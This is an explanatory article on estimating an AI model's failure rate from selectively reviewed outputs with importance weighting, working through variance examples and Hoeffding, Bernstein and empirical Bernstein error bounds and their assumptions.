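# Estimating Model Quality from Selectively Reviewed Outputs: Importance Weighting and Its Error Guarantees

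## How can a few chosen reviews measure a model's quality?

Selective review measures how often an AI model fails when having people check every output would cost too much. The evaluator gives each output in a large collection some chance of review, with higher chances for outputs that look suspicious, then picks outputs at random using these chances. A human reviewer judges the picked outputs. The evaluator weights each verdict in inverse proportion to the output's chance of being picked, so that reviewing suspicious outputs more often does not distort the result. This correction is called importance weighting or inverse-probability weighting. Survey statisticians developed it in the mid-twentieth century to learn about whole populations without a census.

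Selective review is most needed when judging an output takes expertise. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) gives the example of clinical summaries written by large language models, which are slow and expensive to review because a specialist has to weigh accuracy and context. Giving every output the same chance of review avoids the need for correction but wastes labour when the interesting cases are rare. *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation* (Yilmaz, Hayes and colleagues, 2021) considers a classifier that screens tweets for offensive content. If fewer than 7% of the tweets are offensive, a hundred chosen uniformly will include fewer than seven on average, too few to estimate reliably how many the classifier catches. Evaluators usually have some easily obtained hint about which outputs are likely to be problematic, such as the model's own confidence score or a second model's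 output, and would like to use it.

### The pool and the target

The pool is the fixed, finite set of N outputs from which the evaluator picks. A label is the costly verdict on one of them, and the loss l_i turns the verdict on output i into a number from 0 to 1. In the simplest case a failure has loss 1 and a success has loss 0. The pool mean

θ = (1/N) Σ l_i

is the average loss over the whole pool, which full review would reveal. With losses of 0 and 1 it is simply the share of failures.

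The population mean is the expected loss on future items from the source that produced the pool. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines both quantities and estimates the pool mean, since nobody has labels for all possible inputs. The difference between the two means can be large for small pools, and reviewing more of the same pool doesn't reduce it. If a model fails on 20% of everything a source can produce, the failure rate in a random pool of ten outputs typically differs from 20% by about 13 percentage points (one standard deviation). For a pool of 8,000, it typically differs by less than half a point.

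An output's inclusion probability π_i is the chance that the evaluator reviews it. Its draw probability q_t(i) is the chance that step t of a draw-by-draw procedure selects it. Both are called sampling propensities. If the evaluator makes n draws with replacement, using the same probabilities q(i) each time, then π_i = 1 − (1 − q(i))^n. Yilmaz and colleagues use this relation to compare the two ways of sampling. For example, an output with draw probability 0.25 has a 58% chance of being drawn at least once in three draws.

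In most studies with missing data, researchers have to guess the probability that an answer is missing, and a bad guess ruins the correction. Here the evaluator sets the probability that each output is reviewed and so knows it, and Kim rests the validity of the method on that fact. The losses in the pool are fixed, though not yet observed, and only the selection is random. Montaquila and Kalton describe this as the design-based approach in *Sampling from Finite Populations*. "On average" therefore means over imagined repetitions of the selection, with the same pool and the same losses.

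### Two estimates that are right on average

Suppose the evaluator reviews suspicious outputs more often and reports the plain failure rate among the reviewed ones. The expected number of reviewed failures is Σ π_i l_i, and the expected number of reviews is Σ π_i. The ratio of these sums equals θ only if propensities and losses are uncorrelated across the pool, but an evaluator who targets suspicious outputs hopes that outputs with higher propensities have higher losses.

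Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, warn that picking the outputs a model is least certain about will probably overstate its loss, because those items tend to be harder than average. They expect the effect to be stronger for overconfident models, which would also distort comparisons between models. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, add that concentrating review on low-confidence outputs leaves errors among the confident answers underrepresented. Collecting more labels with the same uneven selection does not fix either problem.

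Dividing each loss by its propensity does. Let s_i be 1 if the evaluator reviews output i and 0 otherwise. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate is

(1/N) Σ s_i l_i / π_i,

where only the reviewed outputs contribute. The proof that it is right on average takes two lines:

- s_i equals 1 with probability π_i, so its average is π_i, and the average of s_i l_i / π_i is l_i.
- The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the whole estimate averages (1/N) Σ l_i = θ.

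For the draw-by-draw estimate, the evaluator makes n draws with replacement. If draw t lands on output I_t, the estimate is

(1/n) Σ_t l(I_t) / (N q(I_t)),

with l(I_t) for the loss of the drawn output. The proof is just as short:

- One draw lands on output i with probability q(i), so its term averages Σ q(i) × l_i / (N q(i)) = (1/N) Σ l_i = θ.
- The mean of n terms that each average θ also averages θ.

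The importance weight is the factor that multiplies a reviewed loss. It is 1/π_i in the Horvitz–Thompson estimate and 1/(N q(i)) in the draw-by-draw estimate. Both proofs divide by the propensity, so every output must have a positive propensity. The estimates are right on average even if the hint used to set the propensities is poor or the number of reviews is small.

When a separate biased coin decides whether each output is reviewed, the number of reviews is random, so the evaluator can't set it in advance. Drawing outputs one at a time fixes the number of draws, but the same output can come up twice. Sampling without repeats, or with probabilities that change as labels come in, requires a modified argument. Yilmaz and colleagues prefer coin flips, partly because they allow an output to have inclusion probability 1. In the draw-by-draw scheme, an output can have draw probability 1 only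 if all the others have probability 0.

The ideas are older than machine learning. *On the Theory of Sampling from Finite Populations* (Hansen and Hurwitz, 1943) sampled with replacement and weighted each draw by the inverse of its selection probability. *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (Horvitz and Thompson, 1952) treated unequal probabilities without replacement. The estimate based on inclusion probabilities is named after Horvitz and Thompson, although Narain had proposed it in 1951, according to the history *Sample survey theory and methods*. *Active Risk Estimation* (Sawade, Landwehr and colleagues, 2010) used weighted draws to evaluate predictive models when test items are plentiful but expensive to label. On a spam filter, 70 labels chosen by its method gave an estimate about as accurate as 200 labels chosen uniformly. Its estimate matches the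 draw-by-draw formula above, except that it divides by the sum of the weights drawn, so it is right on average only in the limit of many labels.

### Ten outputs, two failures

In a pool of ten outputs with two failures, the failure rate is θ = 0.2. A quick check flags one of the failures and wrongly flags one good output. The evaluator then randomly and independently selects outputs to review, with probability 0.8 for each flagged output and 0.2 for each of the others.

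The expected number of reviews is 2 × 0.8 + 8 × 0.2 = 3.2, and the expected number of failures among them is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. One failure in 3.2 reviews makes a failure rate of 31%, against a true 20%. (Averaging the raw rate itself, over all rounds with at least one review, gives 33%.)

The weighted estimate multiplies the loss of the flagged failure by 1/0.8 = 1.25 and that of the unflagged failure by 1/0.2 = 5, then divides by N = 10. The flagged failure therefore adds 0.125 to the estimate if the evaluator reviews it, and the unflagged failure adds 0.5 if reviewed. Good outputs add nothing because their loss is 0. The table compares this plan with a uniform one that has the same expected budget, in which every output has inclusion probability 0.32 and importance weight 3.125.

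| Failures that the evaluator reviews | Chance, selective plan | Estimate, selective plan | Chance, uniform plan | Estimate, uniform plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0 | 0.4624 | 0 |
| The flagged one only | 0.64 | 0.125 | 0.2176 | 0.3125 |
| The unflagged one only | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.2176 | 0.3125 |
| Both | 0.16 | 0.625 | 0.1024 | 0.625 |

Under the selective plan, the estimate averages 0.64 × 0.125 + 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.625 = 0.2, as the proof implies. But it is 0.125 or lower in 80% of rounds and 0.5 or higher in the other 20%. An evaluator who runs the procedure once will therefore most likely understate the failure rate, but may overstate it badly.

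Variance measures this scatter: it is the average squared distance between an estimate and its own mean. The indicator s_i has variance π_i(1 − π_i), so s_i l_i / π_i has variance l_i²(1 − π_i)/π_i. With a separate coin for each output the variances add up, and the Horvitz–Thompson estimate has variance

(1/N²) Σ l_i² (1 − π_i)/π_i.

If the selections depend on one another, Montaquila and Kalton's general formula adds a term for each pair of items. In the ten-output pool, the two failures contribute 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the variance is 4.25/100 = 0.0425. The standard deviation is about 0.21, about as large as the failure rate of 0.2 being estimated.

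The uniform plan has variance 2 × (0.68/0.32)/100, which is also 0.0425. Flagging did not reduce the variance because the check missed one of the two failures. That failure has weight 5 and accounts for 0.04 of the 0.0425. If the check had flagged both failures instead of one failure and one good output, the variance would have been 0.005. If it had flagged two good outputs, the variance would have been 0.08. All of these plans are right on average, so an evaluator cannot use that property to choose between them.

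Precision also depends on whether the evaluator scores failures or successes as 1. If the evaluator scores successes as 1 and uses the same selective plan and weights to estimate the success rate of 0.8, the estimate is still right on average, but its variance is 0.2825, more than six times that of the failure-rate estimate. The eight good outputs now contribute to the weighted total, so it varies more with the number of outputs that the coin flips select for review. Deming (1976), in *On Variances of Estimators of a Total Population*, analysed this effect for equal probabilities. Accepting items one by one at random always gives a higher variance than using a sample whose size is fixed in advance. The ratio of the two variances is about 1 + a²/σ², where a is the mean and σ² is the variance between items. This is about 1.25 for a failure rate of 0.2 and about 5 for a success rate of 0.8.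 An evaluator using coin flips therefore gets a more precise success rate by estimating the failure rate and subtracting it from 1.

### Bias, variance and two kinds of interval

Bias is the difference between an estimate's average and its target. The average squared error of any estimate equals its squared bias plus its variance. A larger review budget reduces the variance but doesn't necessarily remove the bias. For example, a pool of 10,000 outputs could consist of a thousand copies of the ten-output pool, with the same propensities and about 3,200 reviews. The weighted estimate would then have a standard deviation of 0.0065, so it would usually land within about one percentage point of the true rate, 20%. The raw failure rate would also vary very little, but it would settle at 31%.

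In tests on real models, estimates with almost no bias still varied widely in precision. Choi and colleagues grouped 8,000 outputs on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, by the model's stated confidence. They sampled at random within each group and weighted the groups by size, which amounts to a Horvitz–Thompson estimate with one inclusion probability per group. Because the benchmark's answers are public, they could repeat the audit 5,000 times and compare each estimate with the true accuracy, 80.54% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Bias stayed near zero throughout. With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points when every group got the same number of labels and 2.46 points when groups got labels in proportion to their size. Since variance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, equal allocation would need more than three times as many labels to match the precision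 of proportional allocation.

Results are mixed when propensities are set item by item. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) used a smaller model to predict where a larger one would do badly on text classification. Their weighted estimates had errors 32% lower than uniform sampling in the median case. Liu and colleagues adapted the same weighted estimate to models that write free-form answers, and it failed to beat uniform sampling on four benchmarks. They attribute this to outputs that the larger model was unsure of but that the smaller model gave a low propensity, so that a few large weights dominated the result, as with the unflagged failure with weight 5 in the earlier example. Their evidence is indirect (a better measure of uncertainty did not fix the estimate), but the explanation fits the variance formula.

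An evaluator who runs the procedure once therefore needs to know how far off the estimate may be. The labels alone leave a wide range of possible values. If three of ten outputs have labels and one of the three is a failure, the pool mean could be anything from 0.1 to 0.8, depending on the seven unreviewed outputs. Choi and colleagues call such limits identification bounds and distinguish them from confidence intervals, which rely on the randomness of the selection. The confidence level, 1 − δ, is the probability over repeated selections that the procedure produces an interval containing the target. The permitted probability of missing the target is δ, which is 0.05 for a 95% interval.

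A concentration bound is an inequality of the form

P(|estimate − θ| ≥ ε) ≤ δ

that holds at every sample size. An asymptotic interval has its stated coverage only in the limit of many labels. The usual recipe for a 95% interval takes the estimate plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard deviations, on the ground that a sum of many small independent terms is close to a normal distribution.

The stronger guarantee requires a wider margin. For 200 labels allocated in proportion to group size, Hoeffding's inequality, the concentration bound that Choi and colleagues use, gives a 95% margin of 9.6 percentage points. The normal approximation, applied to their measured error of 2.46 points, would give 4.8. In their simulations, estimates fell outside the Hoeffding margin less often than the bound allows, as expected, since the inequality must hold even in the worst case.

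At realistic budgets, the narrower interval can contain the true value less often than its stated level. Sawade and colleagues found this with the asymptotic intervals they derived for their weighted estimate, under both uniform and selective sampling, though selective sampling came closer to the stated level. Berrada and colleagues used the bootstrap, resampling their own weighted losses to estimate the error of a single run. Their nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 88% of the time, and they note that the bootstrap has no convergence guarantee in this setting, so its intervals lack even an asymptotic guarantee.

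Sawade and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to samples that contain no failures. The estimated failure rate and its estimated variance are then both zero, so the interval contains only zero. In the ten-output pool, this happens in 16% of rounds under the selective plan and 46% under the uniform plan, although the two plans have the same variance. A nominal 95% interval can therefore contain the true value in at most 84% of rounds under the selective plan and 54% under the uniform plan.

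## How far from the truth can the weighted estimate be?

The normal interval has zero width when a sample contains no failures, because its margin is calculated entirely from the labels. Concentration bounds avoid this because at least part of their margin depends on facts that the evaluator knows before any review. Hoeffding's inequality uses the number of draws and the range of the weighted losses. Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance of those losses, which the empirical Bernstein bound estimates from the labels.

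Suppose the evaluator fixes all the draw probabilities before the first draw and then draws n times with replacement. Draw t produces the weighted loss

X_t = l(I_t) / (N q(I_t)).

The estimate θ̂ is the average of X_1, …, X_n. Each X_t has expected value θ, and the draws are independent because no label affects a later probability.

We further assume that losses lie between 0 and 1 and that every output has a probability of at least τ/N of being drawn. The second assumption, called the propensity floor, limits every importance weight to 1/τ, so X_t lies between 0 and 1/τ. Uniform sampling has τ = 1. With τ = 0.05, the least suspicious outputs keep at least a twentieth of their chance under uniform sampling, and a single failure among them can count as 20 failures. Without a deliberate floor, the largest weight may be too big for the bounds below to be useful.

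### Hoeffding's inequality

For weighted losses, Hoeffding's inequality reads

P(|θ̂ − θ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nτ²ε²).

Setting the right side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the half-width of an interval with confidence 1 − δ:

(1/τ) √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

*Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri) gives the same formula with the maximum weight in place of 1/τ, and it holds for every n. Halving the floor τ doubles the half-width, and the evaluator then needs four times as many reviews to return it to its original size.

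The proof bounds the chance of an overestimate in four steps.

1. Pick any λ > 0. The estimate exceeds θ by at least ε exactly when exp(λ Σ(X_t − θ)) is at least exp(λnε). By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches a level c with probability at most its mean divided by c. The chance of the overestimate is therefore at most exp(−λnε) times the mean of exp(λ Σ(X_t − θ)).
2. Because the draws are independent, the mean of this product is the product of the means. Each factor is the mean of exp(λ(X_t − θ)), known as the moment-generating function.
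3. If X_t stays in an interval of width R, each factor is at most exp(λ²R²/8). This is Hoeffding's lemma. It follows from the fact that no variable confined to such an interval can have variance above R²/4.
4. The chance is now at most exp(−λnε + nλ²R²/8). The best choice, λ = 4ε/R², gives exp(−2nε²/R²), and R = 1/τ. Underestimates obey the same limit, hence the factor 2.

Step 3 makes the bound looser than necessary because Hoeffding's inequality allows for a variance of R²/4, which importance weighting rules out. X_t would have that variance only if it were at each end of its range half the time. With τ = 0.05, the weighted loss would then be 20 on half the draws and 0 on the rest, for an average of 10. But the average is θ, which cannot exceed 1.

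### Bernstein's inequality

The largest variance that weighted losses can really have is much smaller. The average square of X_t is

Σ q(i) (l_i / (N q(i)))² = (1/N) Σ l_i² / (N q(i)) ≤ θ/τ,

so the variance σ² is at most of order 1/τ, while Hoeffding's lemma allows for 1/(4τ²). The square of a weight is large, but a heavily weighted output comes up rarely, and one factor of 1/τ cancels. Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2010), in *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints*, use the coin-flip version of this fact. If a coin with probability P decides whether to request a label, the weighted term has size at most 1/P and variance at most 1/P.

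Bernstein's inequality turns the smaller variance into a smaller margin. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|θ̂ − θ| ≤ σ √(2 ln(2/δ) / n) + ln(2/δ) / (3τn).

Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, quote the one-sided form for variables between 0 and 1, but call it Bennett's inequality, which is the name of a closely related result.

The proof keeps steps 1 and 2 and replaces Hoeffding's lemma. Expand exp(λ(X_t − θ)) as a power series and take averages. The first-order term vanishes because X_t averages θ, and the second-order term is λ²σ²/2. For the higher powers, |X_t − θ| never exceeds some limit b, so the average of |X_t − θ|^k is at most σ²b^(k−2). Since k! is at least 2 × 3^(k−2), a geometric series dominates the rest, and the moment-generating function is at most

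exp(λ²σ² / (2(1 − λb/3))) for 0 < λ < 3/b.

Choosing the best λ gives the half-width σ √(2 ln(2/δ)/n) + b ln(2/δ)/(3n), and b = 1/τ for losses between 0 and 1.

If σ is set to 1/(2τ), the largest value the range allows, the leading term of this formula equals Hoeffding's half-width. Bernstein's bound uses the actual σ instead, so the floor τ appears directly only in the second term, which shrinks as 1/n while the leading term shrinks as 1/√n. The second term accounts for rare draws with heavy weights. One failure at the maximum weight moves the estimate by 1/(τn), and at 95% confidence the second term is about 1.2 times that amount.

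An evaluator who doesn't know σ can still limit it before any review. Cortes and colleagues replace the variance in Bernstein's inequality with the average square of the weights, which for draws from a pool equals

(1/N) Σ 1/(N q(i)),

the average weight across the pool. The evaluator sets every q(i) and can compute this number exactly. Suppose 2% of the outputs sit at a floor of τ = 0.05 and the other 98% share the remaining probability equally. The maximum weight is 20, but the average weight is only 1.36. With 1,200 draws and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's half-width is 0.78 and Bernstein's is 0.11. Cortes and colleagues also show that no better analysis can remove the dependence on the squared weights altogether. When every loss is 1, the weights alone make the estimate vary, and with at least a small fixed probability the error reaches half the standard deviation of the weights divided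 by √n.

Hoeffding's inequality can still give a tighter bound than Bernstein's when the weights are nearly equal. Under uniform sampling with a 20% failure rate, its 95% half-width is smaller for up to 20 reviews. *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reweights training examples to match a population with different class frequencies, and its error bound uses the smaller of a Hoeffding-type and a Bernstein-type term. An evaluator may do the same without lowering the confidence level if both half-widths are available before the labels arrive.

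Both proofs need independent terms, but the terms may have different distributions. The proofs therefore cover the plan in which a separate coin flip determines whether each output is reviewed. Hoeffding's margin then depends on all the weights. *Hoeffding and Bernstein inequalities for weighted sums of exchangeable random variables* (2024) gives the general rule that, for fixed weights, the margin is proportional to the square root of the sum of their squares. For the earlier pool of 10,000 outputs, with inclusion probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the 95% half-width is 6.1 percentage points by Hoeffding, 1.8 by Bernstein with the true variance and 1.3 by the normal approximation.

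### The number of reviews for a given error

For draws with replacement, solving Hoeffding's inequality for n shows that an error below ε with confidence 1 − δ needs

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2τ²ε²).

For Bernstein's inequality it is enough to have

n ≥ 2σ² ln(2/δ) / ε² + 2 ln(2/δ) / (3τε).

The table shows how many reviews are needed for an error of at most 5 percentage points at 95% confidence as the floor falls, assuming σ² stays at 0.25.

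| Floor τ | Largest weight | Reviews, Hoeffding | Reviews, Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (uniform) | 1 | 738 | 787 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2,952 | 837 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 18,445 | 984 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 295,111 | 1,722 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 7,377,759 | 5,657 |

The normal approximation asks for 385 reviews in every row, since it ignores the floor once the variance is given.

Holding the variance at 0.25 is favourable because it assumes that outputs at the floor seldom fail, so the large weights mostly multiply zeros. If the evaluator knows only that σ² is at most 1/τ, Bernstein's formula requires about 60,000 reviews at τ = 0.05. This is a fifth of Hoeffding's number but still far more than most evaluators can carry out. A low floor is therefore practical only with good evidence that the variance is small.

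### Estimating the variance from the labels

The labels themselves are the obvious source of such evidence. The empirical Bernstein bound of Maurer and Pontil puts the sample variance V in place of σ² and enlarges the second term to pay for the substitution. They state it for variables between 0 and 1, so the last term must be multiplied by the range R of the weighted losses. The two-sided version is then

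|θ̂ − θ| ≤ √(2V ln(4/δ) / n) + 7R ln(4/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

The proof of the empirical Bernstein bound combines two bounds, each of which may fail with a small probability. The first is Bernstein's inequality, which uses the unknown true standard deviation σ. The second is that σ exceeds the sample standard deviation by at most R √(2 ln(1/δ′)/(n − 1)), with probability at least 1 − δ′. Substituting the second into the first produces the extra margin, and dividing δ among the possible failures turns ln(2/δ) into ln(4/δ). Maurer and Pontil prove the result for independent variables that may have different distributions, so the draw probabilities may change from step to step if the evaluator fixed the schedule in advance.

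Without weights, the guaranteed error is moderate. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper that bounds the performance of learned control policies, compares Hoeffding's inequality with the empirical Bernstein bound for any metric with a known range. It predicts that the empirical Bernstein bound will be much tighter when a policy is reliable. The same reasoning applies to uniform review of a model that fails 5% of the time. With 1,200 labels, the empirical Bernstein half-width is about 2.7 percentage points, compared with 3.9 for Hoeffding.

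Large weights make the empirical Bernstein interval much wider, because it multiplies R by a constant seven times the one in Bernstein's second term. The extra width is needed to allow for failures that the sample may have missed. Suppose 1% of the outputs in a pool fail and the automatic check overlooked all of them, so that each is reviewed with only the minimum probability of 0.05. One draw then finds a failure with probability 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. In 55% of rounds with 1,200 draws, the evaluator sees no failures and the normal interval shrinks to the single point zero, although the true variance is 0.20. The normal interval's coverage is therefore at most 45%. In the rounds with no observed failures, the empirical Bernstein interval runs from 0 to 0.17, which is wide but contains the true failure rate of 1%.

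### 1,200 labels and a floor of 0.05

Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, show how loose a bound from the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality can be. Their method predicts a model's result on every benchmark question and corrects the average prediction with weighted prediction errors from the questions it labels. For τ = 0.05 and 1,200 labels, they report a 95% half-width of about 1.57 from this inequality, which extends Hoeffding's inequality to sampling rules that adapt to earlier results. The model's accuracy must lie between 0 and 1, so the interval does not rule out any possible value.

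The figure is easy to reproduce. A prediction error lies between −1 and 1, and a weight of up to 20 stretches that to a range from −20 to 20, with width 40. The half-width is

40 × √(ln 40 / 2,400) = 1.57.

The table compares it with the other bounds for fixed sampling probabilities, where the same formula applies.

| Method | What it uses about the variance per draw | 95% half-width |
|---|---|---|
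| Hoeffding | Nothing | 1.57 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Sample variance of 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Bernstein | At most 20, from the floor | 0.37 |
| Bernstein | True variance of 0.25 | 0.061 |
| Normal approximation | Variance of 0.25, taken as known | 0.028 |

Most of the distance between 1.57 and 0.061 comes from the standard deviation. Hoeffding's inequality allows for 20, half the width of the range, and the actual value is 0.5. Replacing one with the other divides the half-width by 40 and leaves 0.039. Bernstein's second term adds 0.022. (Here b is 21, since a weighted error can reach 20 and its mean can lie up to 1 away on the other side of zero.)

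The normal approximation drops the second term of Bernstein's bound and uses a multiplier of 1.96 in the leading term, instead of √(2 ln 40) = 2.72. Bernstein's multiplier is larger because the bound is proved through Markov's inequality and holds for every distribution with the given variance and range.

The empirical Bernstein bound is no better here than the bound from the floor alone, which needs no labels. With 1,200 draws and a range of 40, the true standard deviation could be nearly 4 even when the sample standard deviation is 0.5. The second term of the empirical bound contributes 0.34 of the total 0.38, and it remains larger than the first until there are about 76,000 labels. When the variance is known, the leading term of Bernstein's inequality becomes the larger one after about 360 labels.

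With Hoeffding's inequality, reducing the half-width to 0.5 would take 11,805 labels, nearly as many as the questions in MMLU-Pro, one of the benchmarks in the study, which has about 12,000. Wu and colleagues call such bounds prohibitively conservative, leave sharper ones to future work and use normal intervals. In their tests, across 2,200 models with 100 repetitions each, the average coverage of the nominal 95% intervals was close to 95%. Even at the smallest budgets, a few hundred labels, it fell short by less than one percentage point. These results are for particular benchmarks and a sampling rule with a floor, so they don't guarantee the asymptotic interval's coverage at 1,200 labels.

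### Hoeffding's bound in simulated audits

Hoeffding's inequality does much better when the weights are mild, as in the October 2026 audits of GPT-5.5 by Choi and colleagues. They grouped the answers by splitting the model's stated confidence into five equal-width bands and merging neighbouring bands until each group held at least 25 answers. They sampled each group without replacement and compared three rules for dividing the labels among the groups, at five labelling budgets.

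With n_j labels from a group of N_j answers, each label carries the weight N_j/(N n_j) in the final estimate. Hoeffding's inequality, which also holds for sampling without repeats, then gives

P(|θ̂ − θ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2ε² / Σ_j (N_j/N)²/n_j).

Proportional allocation minimizes the sum in the denominator, at 1/n, which makes the bound the same as for uniform sampling. Equal allocation has a much larger typical error because it takes too few labels from the large groups, and each of those labels gets a large weight. The third rule, Neyman allocation, gives more labels to groups that are large and internally mixed. With 200 labels, it reduced the error only slightly, from 2.46 points under proportional allocation to 2.41, even though the simulation used the true variance in each group, which a real auditor wouldn't know.

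We can estimate how much less often large errors occurred than the Hoeffding bounds allow from the measured error of 2.46 points. The results below are for proportional allocation with 200 labels and assume that the estimates are roughly normal.

| Size of the miss | Hoeffding limit on its probability | Frequency implied by the measured error |
|---|---|---|
| At least 2.5 points | None (the formula gives 1.56) | 31% |
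| At least 5 points | 74% | 4% |
| At least 7.5 points | 21% | 0.2% |

The gap looks smaller when measured in labels. To keep the error below 5 points with 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires 738 labels under proportional allocation, while the normal approximation with the measured error requires about 186. A factor of about two in this fourfold difference comes from the variance. The worst case is 0.25 per label, but the measured variance was about 0.12 because GPT-5.5 was right about 80% of the time and the grouping removed some of the remaining variation. The other factor of about two comes from Hoeffding's larger multiplier, 2.72 instead of 1.96, which is squared when calculating the number of labels.

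The comparison covers only allocations that the auditor fixes in advance. Choi and colleagues also tried a two-stage design in which pilot labels determine the allocation of later labels, but they left it out of the test of the bounds. Their labels came from the benchmark's answer key, so they contained no reviewer mistakes. With human reviewers, any of these bounds would limit how far the estimate could be from the result of a full review. By their formula, a reviewer who accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones would rate a model with 80% accuracy at 78%, even after reviewing the whole pool.

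### When a loose bound is worth its price

Whether the extra width matters depends on the decision. Suppose a company will deploy GPT-5.5 only if its error rate on this pool is below 30%, and an audit with 200 proportionally allocated labels estimates the true rate exactly, at 19.5%. Hoeffding's margin of 9.6 points puts the upper end at 29.1%, so the company needs no more labels and no assumption about the variance or shape of the distribution. If the limit were 25%, the normal interval would still fall below it, with an upper end of 24.3%, but Hoeffding's would not. An audit planned from the start with about 600 labels would bring Hoeffding's interval below 25% with the same estimate, so the firmer guarantee would require 400 more reviews. These may cost little for multiple-choice answers but a lot for clinical summaries.

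If only an underestimate of the failure rate would do harm, a one-sided bound is enough. It replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(1/δ) in Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities, which reduces the number of reviews needed at 95% confidence by about a fifth.

Because δ appears only inside a logarithm, going from 95% to 99.9% confidence roughly doubles the reviews that either inequality requires, while the allowed probability of a miss falls by a factor of fifty. The normal approximation still requires fewer reviews, but its advantage shrinks. Bernstein's leading term is 39% wider than the normal interval at 95% confidence and 18% wider at 99.9%. The approximation is also harder to trust at 99.9%, because it then depends on the far tails of the estimate's distribution, where a few heavily weighted failures matter most.

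When the weights are large, it is often better to change the sampling plan before collecting more labels. Raising the floor from 0.05 to 0.2 cuts the number of reviews Hoeffding's bound requires by a factor of 16. If the variance stays the same, it also cuts Bernstein's requirement in the earlier table from 1,722 reviews to 984. The higher floor leaves the evaluator less freedom to concentrate on suspicious outputs, which may raise the variance, but it makes any failures the check has overlooked four times as likely to come up at each draw.

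## What must be true of the sampling probabilities?

The bounds above assume that the weights undo the selection exactly. This requires that every output has some chance of review, that the evaluator has recorded those chances correctly, that labels don't go missing because of what they would have shown, and that the labels are right. If one of these assumptions fails, the estimate can converge to a wrong value. Collecting more labels doesn't correct this error, and none of the margins calculated so far allows for it.

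### Every output needs a chance of review

Suppose a share ρ of the pool can never be picked, perhaps because a filter removes very long outputs before sampling. If θ_A is the mean loss of the reachable outputs and θ_B that of the rest, then

θ = (1 − ρ) θ_A + ρ θ_B.

The labels tell us only about θ_A, so θ_B could be anything from 0 to 1. Even reviewing every reachable output would show only that θ lies between (1 − ρ)θ_A and (1 − ρ)θ_A + ρ, an interval of width ρ. If ρ is 10% and 5% of the reachable outputs fail, the pool's failure rate is between 4.5% and 14.5%. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate converges to 4.5% because it in effect counts every unreachable output as a success.

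The interval exists only because losses have a known range. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) proves a similar result for data in which different officials chose which cases to label. Every value inside its bounds is compatible with the data, and the bounds also require the labels to have a limited range.

Statisticians call this condition positivity. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, distinguish two ways of violating it. In a deterministic violation, some items have no chance of being sampled, so collecting more data doesn't help. In a stochastic violation, the items could have been sampled but the sample happens to contain none of them, so a larger sample can help.

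An evaluator can rule out the deterministic kind by mixing in uniform sampling. If g(i) are the preferred draw probabilities, each draw uses g with probability 1 − τ and picks uniformly from the pool with probability τ:

q(i) = (1 − τ) g(i) + τ/N.

Every output then has a sampling probability of at least τ/N. Since q(i) is never less than (1 − τ)g(i), the average squared weighted loss grows by a factor of at most 1/(1 − τ). With τ = 0.1, the increase is at most about 11%, and no weight exceeds 10.

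Mixing can't help if some outputs can't be reviewed, for example because of privacy rules. The evaluator can then report the whole interval or change the target to the failure rate of the reviewable outputs. That target is legitimate, but it is no longer the failure rate of the whole pool. In *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) advise medical researchers on choosing such alternative targets.

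### The recorded probabilities must be the true ones

If output i has true inclusion probability π_i but the evaluator divides by a recorded value p_i, the estimate averages (1/N) Σ l_i π_i/p_i. Its bias is

(1/N) Σ l_i (π_i/p_i − 1).

If every true probability is within a relative error a of the recorded one, the bias is at most aθ in either direction. For a failure rate of 20% and a = 0.1, that is two percentage points. Scoring successes as 1 instead of failures raises the mean to 0.8 and the maximum bias to eight points. Relative error can easily be large when the probabilities are small. For example, an output with a recorded probability of 0.01 and a true probability of 0.02 counts double on average.

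An evaluator who sets the probabilities can still record them wrongly. The software may remove duplicates after sampling, or stop once a batch is full, which lowers the chance of selecting outputs near the end of the list. Neither mistake is visible in the labels. To check the recorded probabilities, the evaluator can run the complete selection code thousands of times, without reviewing any outputs, and count how often it selects each one. A quicker check is to add up the weights of the selected outputs and divide by N. The result should be close to 1, although errors in opposite directions can cancel.

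### Labels must not go missing because of the verdict

Reviewers sometimes skip outputs. If a reviewer who receives output i labels it with probability r_i, the real inclusion probability is π_i r_i, and an estimate that divides by π_i alone has expected value (1/N) Σ r_i l_i.

Suppose 20% of the outputs in a pool fail, and reviewers finish 95% of the good outputs but only 70% of the failures, which take longer to judge. The weighted failure rate averages 14%. Rescaling the weights to make up for the missing labels raises it only to 15.6%, because the skipped items fail more often than the finished ones. Without further assumptions, the skipped items, which are 10% of the pool by weight, could all be good or all be failures, so the failure rate could be anywhere from 14% to 24%. To close this gap, the evaluator can have someone finish a random fraction f of the skipped items and divide each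 one's loss by π_i f. If f is one fifth, the weights of these items become five times as large.

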